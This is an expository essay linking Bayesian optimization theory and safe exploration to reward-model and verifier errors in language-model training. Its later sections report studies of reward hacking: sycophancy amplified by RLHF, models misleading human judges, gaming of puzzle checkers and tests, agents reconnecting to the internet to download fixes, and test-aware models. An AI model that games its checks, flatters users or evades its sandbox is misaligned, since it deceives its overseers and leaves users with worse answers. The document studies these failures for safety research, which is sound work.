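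Even the uncertainty an ensemble can express may match its actual errors poorly. According to Afrin and Shihab, Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that language reward models' estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to their error. *RewardUQ* compared four more recent approaches, including ensembles and Bayesian methods, and none was consistently best. Whether training began from a model already tuned to judge answers mattered more than the choice of approach. Increasing model size brought diminishing benefits, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. These tests used a standard set of comparisons and no reinforcement learning, so even the well-calibrated methods might do worse on answers that a policy has found by optimizing against the reward model.

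Cautious methods also need a setting for how cautious to be, and the experiments often used the true objective to choose it. Dao and colleagues chose the threshold for their penalty by checking which values produced the best designs under the true objective on two of their benchmark tasks. Thresholds that were too high or too low gave worse results than no penalty. The improved λ in the summarization test likewise came from comparing gold scores. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* reduces this problem by using one setting for all continuous tasks and another for all discrete ones. A developer with only a fixed data set would have to hope that such a setting also works for their task.

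Proving that a cautious method is safe enough also takes measurements. Afrin and Shihab tried to compute a guaranteed limit on an ensemble's remaining error from 80 pairs of mathematics answers with known correctness. The typical estimate of the error variance was 0.017, but the allowance for having so few pairs was 0.61, which made the limit too loose to be useful. They calculate that a useful limit would need about 100,000 pairs.

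### When caution is enough

These objections matter most when optimization is strong enough to find errors that the reward models share. When optimization is moderate, caution clearly helps and needs no new judgments. Conservative models roughly tripled the score of the best ant-robot design, and the corrected reward model with its moving anchor raised the summarization win rate by about 11 points. These gains required extra computing. Teams have good reason to use such methods if they have already collected their comparisons or if each measurement takes months.

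Caution can also let a policy train further on each round of feedback before its answers need checking, and the same ensemble can help choose which answers to check. *RewardUQ* lists both uses of reward uncertainty in recent work: subtracting it from the reward during training, and asking people to judge the answers where it is largest. Neither would catch answers that all the models overrate, so people should also judge some answers picked at random from the latest policy, including those on which the models agree.

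## What if the score that comes back is not the true objective?

Suppose people judge the policy's newest answers as often as needed, but some of their judgments are wrong. The proof for GP-UCB relies on observations of the true objective f. If every query instead returns the value of another function g plus noise, the same proof, with its assumptions now applied to g, shows that the average regret under g goes to zero. It doesn't guarantee anything about f, so its practical value depends on where and by how much g differs from f.

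### A scorer that is slightly wrong everywhere

Suppose g(x) is within ε of f(x) at every point. Let x̂ be the best point under g and x* the best under f. Then:

- f(x̂) ≥ g(x̂) − ε, because the scorer is off by at most ε at x̂.
- g(x̂) ≥ g(x*), because x̂ is the best point under g.
- g(x*) ≥ f(x*) − ε, because the scorer is off by at most ε at x*.

Together these give f(x̂) ≥ f(x*) − 2ε, so choosing the answer with the highest score loses at most 2ε. If a judge's ratings on a ten-point scale are never off by more than half a point, the answer the judge rates highest is at most one point worse than the best answer. The loss comes close to a full point only if the judge underrates the best answer by about half a point and overrates the chosen one by about as much.

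*Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* applies the same reasoning to a whole search. Over T rounds, the cumulative regrets under f and g differ by at most 2εT, and the paper proves that some loss of order εT is unavoidable. Repeated readings don't reduce the error, because it is the same each time. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of 100 readings at one point is typically within 0.05 of g, but a fixed error of 0.5 remains after any number of readings. The paper therefore changes GP-UCB by adding ε√t/s to the weight on σ, where s is the standard deviation of the noise. After t readings at one point, σ there is about s/√t, so the extra width is about ε, and the interval can't become narrower than the possible error.

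The 2ε bound has a more precise version. Write e(x) = g(x) − f(x) for the scorer's error. Since g(x̂) is at least g(x*),

f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ e(x̂) − e(x*).

The loss therefore depends on how much more the scorer overrates the chosen answer than the best one.

### A scorer that is most wrong where the search ends

In the earlier example, point B had a true value of −0.5 and a prediction of 1.5, and one query was enough to send the optimizer back to A, which was worth 0.7. Now suppose that B is a persuasive wrong answer, and that the judge rates it 1.5 every time. Ignoring the noise in the ratings, the surrogate's beliefs about B develop as follows:

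| Queries of B | Estimate | Interval (two standard deviations each way) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 to 3.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.61 to 2.39 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.19 to 1.81 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 1.40 to 1.60 |

The first three intervals are the same as when the surrogate's own predictions were used as data, even though a person looked at B each time here. The optimizer keeps choosing B and loses 1.2 in every round, as it did with a frozen surrogate. Its confidence that B is the best point also keeps growing.

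As with a reward model, testing the judge on ordinary answers may not reveal the problem, because the search moves toward the rare answers that the judge overrates.

Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes an early case from robotics simulation in which a virtual claw was supposed to grab a ball but earned a human observer's approval by hovering in front of it.

### Random mistakes and consistent ones

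In some of the Atari runs by Ibarz and colleagues, human contractors compared the clips, while in others a program did. Agents trained on the human labels did better than those trained on the program's labels in Beamrider, clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and about the same in most of the other games. Feedback continued throughout training in both versions, so a lack of new judgments can't explain the gap. But the human labels arrived more slowly, about every twelve rounds of training instead of after each one, which may have contributed.

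Ibarz and colleagues found two kinds of error in the human labels. The first was random mistakes, which occurred in 5% to 10% of comparisons. Adding mistakes at that rate to the program's labels made little difference in most games, but substantially hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. A judge who picks the better clip 90% of the time still ranks the clips correctly on average.

The second kind was a consistent preference for something other than the score. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors marked clips down when the character died. The game's score has no penalty for dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than scoring points, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart. More labels from the same people would only have taught the reward model these preferences more precisely.

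The best-studied preference of this kind in language models is for agreement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of Anthropic's comparison data in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People and reward models sometimes chose a well-written answer that flattered the user's opinion over a correct one.

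Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes sycophancy worse. When a prompt reveals a false belief, a small amount of optimization increases agreement with it if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under stronger optimization, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can be enough to increase agreement.

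For example, suppose the starting policy agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one in 62% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the agreeing answer then scores 0.5 higher. If nothing else affects the score, the optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength λ multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.5/λ). It agrees 54% of the time with λ = 0.5 and 98% of the time with λ = 0.1. The reward model in this example correctly predicts how often raters prefer each answer, so more comparisons would only confirm the 62% figure.

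Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common in their experiments, and agreement shifted in every configuration they tried. It is less clear whether RLHF is the original source of sycophancy. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, one study found sycophancy in models before RLHF, but a later test on OpenAI's base models did not replicate this finding.

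### Does training on approval make answers more convincing than correct?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with human judges and questions whose correct answers were known. In one task, models answered questions about a long story and argued for their answers; in the other, they wrote programs. Judges had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

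After RLHF, the judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' outputs, but the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. In the story task, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. Some arguments used invented or selectively chosen evidence. In the programming task, training rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, to imitate judges who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The trained model's programs were harder to read and could pass the judges' tests while still being partly wrong.

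The story experiments have serious problems, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model was not given the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right, and the policy had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

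Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two story experiments with full stories, a newer language model and written reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. They did not repeat the human study, the other story experiment or the programming experiment. They did find that about a third of the programming prompts had also been cut short. They accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that the original experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

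The two sets of results fit the bound on e(x̂) − e(x*). A scorer without the story gives a well-argued wrong answer as much credit as a well-argued right one, so the search can end on a wrong answer. With the story, the scorer can tell many of the right and wrong answers apart. Real judges fall in between, depending on how much they know and how much time they have.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which language models discussed political issues with 76,977 people in Britain and aimed to persuade them. For some conversations, the researchers trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change the person's mind, generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest prediction. With openly available models, this increased the shift in opinion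 by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

The inaccuracy may have been a side effect of making more claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. But whether or not the false claims helped persuade people, selecting for persuasiveness lowered accuracy, which is what matters to someone who wants accurate answers.

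People are easier to convince of true answers than false ones, and they can learn from feedback. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that participants who got no feedback came to accept an assistant's answer 81% of the time when it argued for a true answer and 48% when it argued for a false one. In a version with written hints instead of conversation, feedback, which required someone to know the right answers, cut people's reliance on unhelpful hints from 29% to 4% but hardly changed their reliance on helpful ones.

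### Scoring every answer with a program

The closest counterpart to Bayesian optimization in language-model training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks every answer in tasks such as mathematics and coding. If the checker computes the true objective f, the policy can't earn reward for an answer that scores poorly on f.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens if the checker computes something other than the true objective. Their models explained why access-control rules allowed or blocked requests. The rules used ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. These features had only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program could work out exactly which features determined each decision. An explanation's true score was high if it cited those features and no others. The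 researchers trained the same 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with different checkers, and computed the true score of every answer without using it in training.

| What the checker rewarded | Checker's final score | True score (0.731 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| The true score itself | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Citing enough features to settle the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Citing all the features that mattered, with no penalty for extras | 0.974 | 0.692 |
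| Stating the right decision, whatever the reasons | 1.000 | 0.714 |

In the second and third rows, the model learned to pad its explanations. One late explanation cited eight features when three had determined the decision. Although every answer got a fresh score, the true score fell while the checker's score rose. In the last row, by contrast, nearly every answer already stated the right decision, so all the answers to a question got the same reward, and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps.

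A checker that could not distinguish certain similar features did no clear harm. Its two runs ended with true scores of 0.844 and 0.806, compared with 0.838 and 0.905 for the exact checker. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues had measured how often each checker ranked the worse of two explanations higher. This checker did so 3% of the time, compared with 21% for the one that rewarded citing enough features. As the bound on e(x̂) − e(x*) suggests, errors matter when they change which answer scores highest. In ten repetitions with other models and settings, the checker that rewarded citing enough features always caused some loss compared with exact rewards, but the loss varied a lot and was within two standard errors of zero in three of the ten.

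### Passing tests without solving the task

For most software, the checker is a set of tests that run the program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Wen and colleagues' programming problems had 34 tests on average, but a function that takes a single 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible inputs. A program that stores the right outputs for the tested inputs and returns zero for all others would pass. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) warns that a checker that runs only tests the model can see, or that accepts printed output as proof of correctness, can reward code that does not do its job.

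*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) documents models doing something similar on logic puzzles. Each puzzle described several trains and asked for a rule that separates the eastbound trains from the westbound ones, such as "eastbound trains have a red car." The checker tested only whether the answer classified the given trains correctly. Some models skipped the rule and listed the eastbound trains by name, which passes the check but is useless for any other train. GPT-5-mini did this 0 times at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 times at medium and 84 times at the highest. Models sometimes wrote the list in the form of a rule, which made it harder to spot.

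Helff and colleagues then built a stricter checker, which renames all the trains and cars before testing the answer. A real rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. They trained two copies of a model, changing only the checker. A gap between the two scores opened midway through training with the original checker and kept growing, but it stayed near zero with the stricter checker.

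Models that work inside a computer system can also pass a test by looking up the answer. Many training tasks ask a model to fix a bug in a real software project, and the project's files sometimes contain a record of the fix its programmers later made. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a training experiment in which a model tended to look for these records. The developers of another model had already removed such records, according to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), but later in training their agents reconnected the project to the internet and downloaded its history. The developers then blocked the commands involved, reviewed the agents' work, and found that the cheating had effectively stopped.

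*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, shows why such shortcuts spread. Attempts in which the model retrieved an existing solution passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts, so training on test results rewards retrieval. The team added one program to filter out badly specified tasks and another to monitor how the model reached its answer. On three sets of software problems, the share solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved without cheating rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

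Gaming can also make a finished model hard to evaluate. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software task, measured in human working time, at which a model fails half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, its trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure reliable.

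### What a proof checker cannot check

A formal proof checker is much harder to game. The model writes a proof in a computer language, and the checker tests every step against the rules of logic. An accepted proof covers all the cases in the statement, including those no one would have thought to test. Apart from faults in the checker, the remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't express what people wanted to prove.

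That gap can still be large. Suppose someone wants a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but leaves the word "prime" out of the formal version. The model can then prove the statement in one line by writing the number n as 1 + (n − 1). The proof is valid for the formal statement, so running the checker again would not reveal the mistake. Shapira and colleagues call a reward bias in such settings a specification failure, because a correctly specified checker would distinguish good outcomes from bad ones.

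This error is easier to control than a judge's error. If people write the formal statement before training, it doesn't change as the policy improves, so one careful reading of it is enough for every proof the policy submits. This is no longer true if the policy also writes the statements and is rewarded for proving them, because training can then favor statements that are easy to prove and look right but aren't.

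### Can a score be close enough?

*The Verification Horizon* argues that no one can query the true objective when the goal is open-ended. People often can't say everything they want from a program until they see one that does something else. Tests, written criteria and reward models are all stand-ins for what people want, and a stronger model finds more ways to satisfy the stand-in without doing what they want. The team concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow."

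People may also disagree about what the true objective is. Ibarz and colleagues counted the Atari contractors' dislike of dying as an error because the game's score ignores deaths, but someone who wanted a careful player might say that the score was wrong. Everyone agrees on what a temperature sensor is supposed to measure, but people may disagree about what makes political advice or fiction good, even after reading it and having plenty of time to think.

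However, several of these experiments achieved large improvements without a perfect scorer. Renaming the trains removed the incentive to list them, and giving the scorer and the policy the full story coincided with a large rise in accuracy. The Qwen Team also reduced cheating, and for websites it built a judge that clicks through the finished page in a browser. This judge was less prone to rewarding length than judges that only read the code. These improvements made the scorer sensitive to a difference it had previously missed, and none required a complete definition of what people want.

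The 2ε bound supports this more hopeful view only if the error stays small at the answers that training reaches. A scorer can meet that condition for the current policy but not for a stronger one, as happened when the agents reconnected to the internet. Rogero reports that sources generally agree that tests which are harder to exploit reduce gaming, but also that more capable models find more ways to cheat on hard tasks. The evidence on whether these models cheat more often overall is mixed.

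Developers can check for such a failure if they have a slower, more reliable judgment to compare with the usual score. Wen and colleagues had one for their story questions because several people had agreed on the answers without a time limit. A developer could send some of the highest-scoring new answers to a similar panel and correct the scorer whenever the two disagree. This follows the loop of Bayesian optimization, with the usual score as the surrogate and the panel's judgment as the query. The check is only as reliable as the panel, so a wrong answer that would persuade careful experts with unlimited time would still go undetected.

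## What if a query does harm?

Asking a panel of experts to judge an answer takes time and money but rarely hurts anyone, whereas a query that involves stimulating a patient's brain can. According to *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, slightly too much current in the wrong part of the brain can start a seizure, and the safe limits differ between patients. In the paper's simulations, standard Bayesian optimization also took too many samples at the edges of the allowed range. The usual regret guarantee does not rule out harmful queries.

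### What the average leaves out

The GP-UCB bound allows bad queries as long as they become rare. Before any readings, the bound on a query's regret is the full width of the prior interval. For the 46 temperature sensors, where √β_t starts at 3.6, that is 7.2 prior standard deviations. In a search of 10,000 rounds, one query with a regret of 100 adds only 0.01 to the average regret.

This reasoning assumes that the search continues after the bad query. Suppose an optimizer is tuning a machine over 10,000 rounds, and the best setting earns 1 per round. In round three, it tries a setting that earns nothing and destroys the machine. If it chose the best setting in all the other rounds, the usual calculation would give a total regret of 1, or 0.0001 per round. But the machine earns 1 in each of the first two rounds and nothing afterwards, so the actual loss is 9,998, or 0.9998 per round.

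The theorem is still correct, but it doesn't apply here because it assumes that f stays the same whatever the optimizer has tried. It compares each choice with f(x*), the value of the best point, but once the machine is broken, no setting earns 1. Counting the whole future loss as the value of the fatal setting doesn't fix this, because that value would be about −10,000 and the theorem assumes a prior standard deviation of at most 1. The loss would also grow with the planned length of the search, so a single query could make regret proportional to T.

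Some definitions of regret fail to count irreversible harm. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives an example, "Heaven or Hell", in which a wrong choice traps the agent in Hell for good. If regret measures only how far the agent falls short of the best it can still do from its current position, an agent in Hell has no further regret, because all its actions are now equally bad.

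Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the sum of payoffs with a product. Each payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product is the chance of avoiding it altogether. Suppose the chance of catastrophe in round t is 1/(t + 1). Over 1,000 rounds it averages only 0.65%, and it approaches zero as the rounds continue. But the chance of surviving all 1,000 rounds is

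1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 1000/1001 = 1/1001,

or about 0.1%. An algorithm can therefore drive the average risk to zero and still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

### Searching outward from a safe point

Safe Bayesian optimization restricts the queries themselves. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced the best-known method, SafeOpt. It needs a threshold h that no query may fall below, at least one point already known to be safe, and a limit L on how steeply f can change. It then repeats these steps:

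1. Calculate the lower confidence bound ℓ(x) at every point x that it already considers safe.
2. Add every point x′ for which ℓ(x) − L · (distance from x to x′) is at least h for some safe x.
3. Among the safe points, find those that might be the best and those that might help to certify new points.
4. Query whichever of these has the widest confidence interval, and update the surrogate.

Suppose a machine has settings from 0 to 12, any value below 0 damages it, and the value changes by at most 2 per unit of the setting. Engineers know that setting 2 is safe, and after some readings the lower bound on its value is 3. The value can't fall below 0 within 1.5 units, so every setting from 0.5 to 3.5 is safe. If readings at 3.5 give a lower bound of 5, the safe range extends to 6. If the lower bound at 6 is 1, the range extends to 6.5.

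SafeOpt uses pessimistic estimates to decide which points it may query, then uses uncertainty to choose among them. A simpler rule that always queries the safe point with the highest upper bound did worse in Sui and colleagues' simulations. It sometimes neglected points just above the threshold that it needed to explore to expand the safe region.

Under the theorem's assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, every query has a true value of at least h and, after enough rounds, the recommended point is within ε of the best point that the search could reach safely. That point may be much worse than the best one overall. If the machine's value drops below 0 near setting 7 and then rises to 7 at setting 11, SafeOpt never crosses the gap and recommends a setting with a value a little over 5. Sui and colleagues explain that no algorithm could do better with the same information, because it could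 not show in advance that the settings on the far side were safe.

The starting set matters for the same reason. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a paper on mobile networks, warns that a poor starting set combined with cautious settings can leave the search stuck near where it began.

In the earlier example with A, B and C, only A has a lower bound above 0. If the safety threshold is 0, a search that queries only points with lower bounds above it would avoid B. It would also miss C, the best of the three, unless readings at A raised C's lower bound above 0.

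Sui and colleagues also compared SafeOpt with GP-UCB on film ratings, using the average rating as the threshold. For one user, both started from *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had rated 5 out of 5. SafeOpt's first four recommendations were all above the threshold, while GP-UCB's fourth, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, was below it. On data from spinal stimulation in injured rats, where a bad choice can be painful, GP-UCB also soon fell below the threshold, while SafeOpt safely explored much of the region it could reach.

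### When the confidence bounds are wrong

A confidence interval that is too narrow may increase regret in ordinary Bayesian optimization, but in SafeOpt it can lead to an unsafe query, which the method is supposed to prevent. The theoretical intervals are often so wide that the search can't expand, so engineers usually pick a narrower width by habit. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reports that most practical applications set the weight on the standard deviation to a constant such as 2 or 3, which often invalidates the guarantee.

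Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) tested the possible effects of this habit in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*. They generated a smooth function, set the threshold slightly below its average value, and ran SafeOpt on it 10,000 times from random safe points.

| Weight on the standard deviation | Runs with at least one unsafe query |
|---|---|
| Always 2 | 2,862 |
| Calculated with the correct limit on roughness | 0 |
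| Calculated with a limit that was too low | 1,338 |

The calculated weights were supposed to keep the failure rate below 1%, or 100 runs. They depend on the norm of f, which measures its roughness, and the last row used a norm of 2.5 when the true value was 10. The test covered only one function, with a demanding threshold, so the failure rates may not be typical. But Fiedler and colleagues know of no practical way to work out a limit on the norm from what engineers usually know, and guessing very high may make the intervals too wide for the search to expand.

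Their alternative takes the safety decision away from the surrogate. If a reading at x is y, the noise never exceeds E, and f never changes faster than L, then x′ is safe whenever

y − E − L · (distance from x to x′) ≥ h.

If a setting gives a reading of 3, the noise is at most 0.5, the slope is at most 2 and the safety threshold is 0, then every setting within 1.25 units of it is safe. This is certain if the noise and slope bounds are correct, even if the kernel is completely wrong. Engineers can often judge a maximum slope more easily than a norm, but they still have to know it beforehand, because any new queries used to estimate it would already have to be safe.

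### Tests on real machines, and newer guarantees

Despite these problems, safe Bayesian optimization has worked on real equipment. *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2022) reports promising results with a version that limits the size of each step. The method tuned up to 16 parameters under 224 constraints on two accelerators in Switzerland.

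Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, tuned two control parameters of a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a rotating arm has to balance upright. A trial was safe if the arm stayed within 90 degrees of its central position and the rod leaned no more than 45 degrees. The search started from one safe pair among 10,201 candidates. It ran for 20 trials without breaking either limit and found a pair that made the rod swing much less.

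Tokmak and colleagues avoid needing a norm by generating many random functions that agree with the readings and using their lowest and highest values at each point as the interval. The guarantee then requires the true function to come from the same distribution as the random ones, again an assumption about the prior. The guarantee also covers only one trial at a time. At their settings, each trial is safe with a probability of at least 90%, with 99.9% confidence in the sampling. If failures were independent and happened 10% of the time, all 20 trials would be safe in only 12% of searches, so the pendulum did better than the theorem guarantees.

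In medicine, safety often means doing no worse than the usual treatment. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) points out that a query can't fully check this, because a patient who receives the new drug doesn't also receive the usual one. Its method estimates an upper limit for the result under the usual treatment and compares the new drug's result with that limit. If doctors accept a shortfall of 3 points, a new drug that lowers blood pressure by 12 points passes against a limit of 14, because it falls only 2 points short.

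The method guarantees a limit on the share of violations, such as 1%, and becomes more cautious when violations are too frequent. In a trial of 1,000 patients, a 1% limit would allow ten violations, which may be acceptable if the harm is a temporary rise in blood pressure, but not if it is death. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* describes related methods that allow a fixed number of failures, for example when a robot can survive a few crashes. It adds that a crashed experiment may return no value, so a harmful query can also fail to provide the information meant to justify it.

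### Reading a policy's answer and carrying out its action

For a language model that only writes text, querying the true objective is usually harmless, because a person can read even a terrible answer, judge it and throw it away. Developers can therefore tolerate the bad early queries that a regret bound allows. There are exceptions, such as when Hackenburg and colleagues could measure how persuasive an answer was only by showing it to people, whose opinions might then change.

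When a policy acts, however, a query can do harm. Suppose an agent proposes to delete old records from a company's database. A manager can read the plan safely, but the manager's opinion of it may be wrong. Running the plan would reveal its true value, but by then the company may have lost records it needed.

SafeOpt offers only limited help. Developers could treat the starting policy as the known safe point, but they would also need valid confidence intervals and a measure of distance under which nearby actions have similar results. Similarity in wording doesn't provide that measure, because one misplaced space in a command that deletes files can change the target from a single folder to the whole disk. The accelerator search also had at most 16 parameters, whereas a language model has billions.

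### Simulations and sandboxes

Developers can instead test the action in a simulator, which calculates what would happen, or in a sandbox, an isolated computer system that runs the policy's real commands. In a sandbox, the policy can delete a copy of the database without affecting the original. Both methods allow as many queries as the search needs, including ones that would do harm in the real world.

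Roboticists already combine such tests with real trials. According to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, one group used simulations to reduce a robot search from 50 parameters to 2. But engineers may not know the right simulator settings, so one method prepares several simulations with different settings and uses real trials to choose among them.

A substitute provides more information when its results are more closely related to real ones. Suppose an action's simulated and real values both have a prior variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ. Under a Gaussian process, even unlimited simulated readings leave a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²) for the real value. This is 0.44 with a correlation of 0.9, and 0.87 with a correlation of 0.5. Only real readings, or better knowledge of how the two values are related, can reduce it.

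Rare failures are hard to rule out even if the sandbox is perfectly realistic. If 3,000 independent tests produce no harmful action, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. An agent that takes a million actions a day could then take about 1,000 harmful ones.

Unlike a pendulum, a language model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models. Given one test prompt and one prompt from ordinary use, the best classifier for each model would pick out the test more than 70% of the time. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which nine frontier models judged whether each of 1,000 transcripts came from a test. On the same measure, where guessing gives 50%, scores reached 83% overall and 95% for transcripts of agents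 at work, where sandboxes matter most.

However, a model can recognize a test without changing its behavior. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tested 37 open models and found that detection and behavior can diverge substantially. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had compliance rates that differed by more than 1% between the two settings. It also cites work finding that models behave much the same whether or not they mention being tested. These results suggest that the gap is small for many models, but a developer can't assume that it is small for a new one. Sandbox training alone can't remove the gap, because a policy that behaves well only in the sandbox earns the same reward there as one that behaves well everywhere.

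Another substitute is to ask someone before acting. Plaut and colleagues study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do, so it never has to try an unknown action to learn about it. They prove that, in general, such an agent must either ask constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. But if advice for one situation is nearly as good in similar situations, and the mentor's way of choosing is simple enough to learn, the agent's total risk approaches the mentor's while the share of rounds in which it asks falls toward zero.
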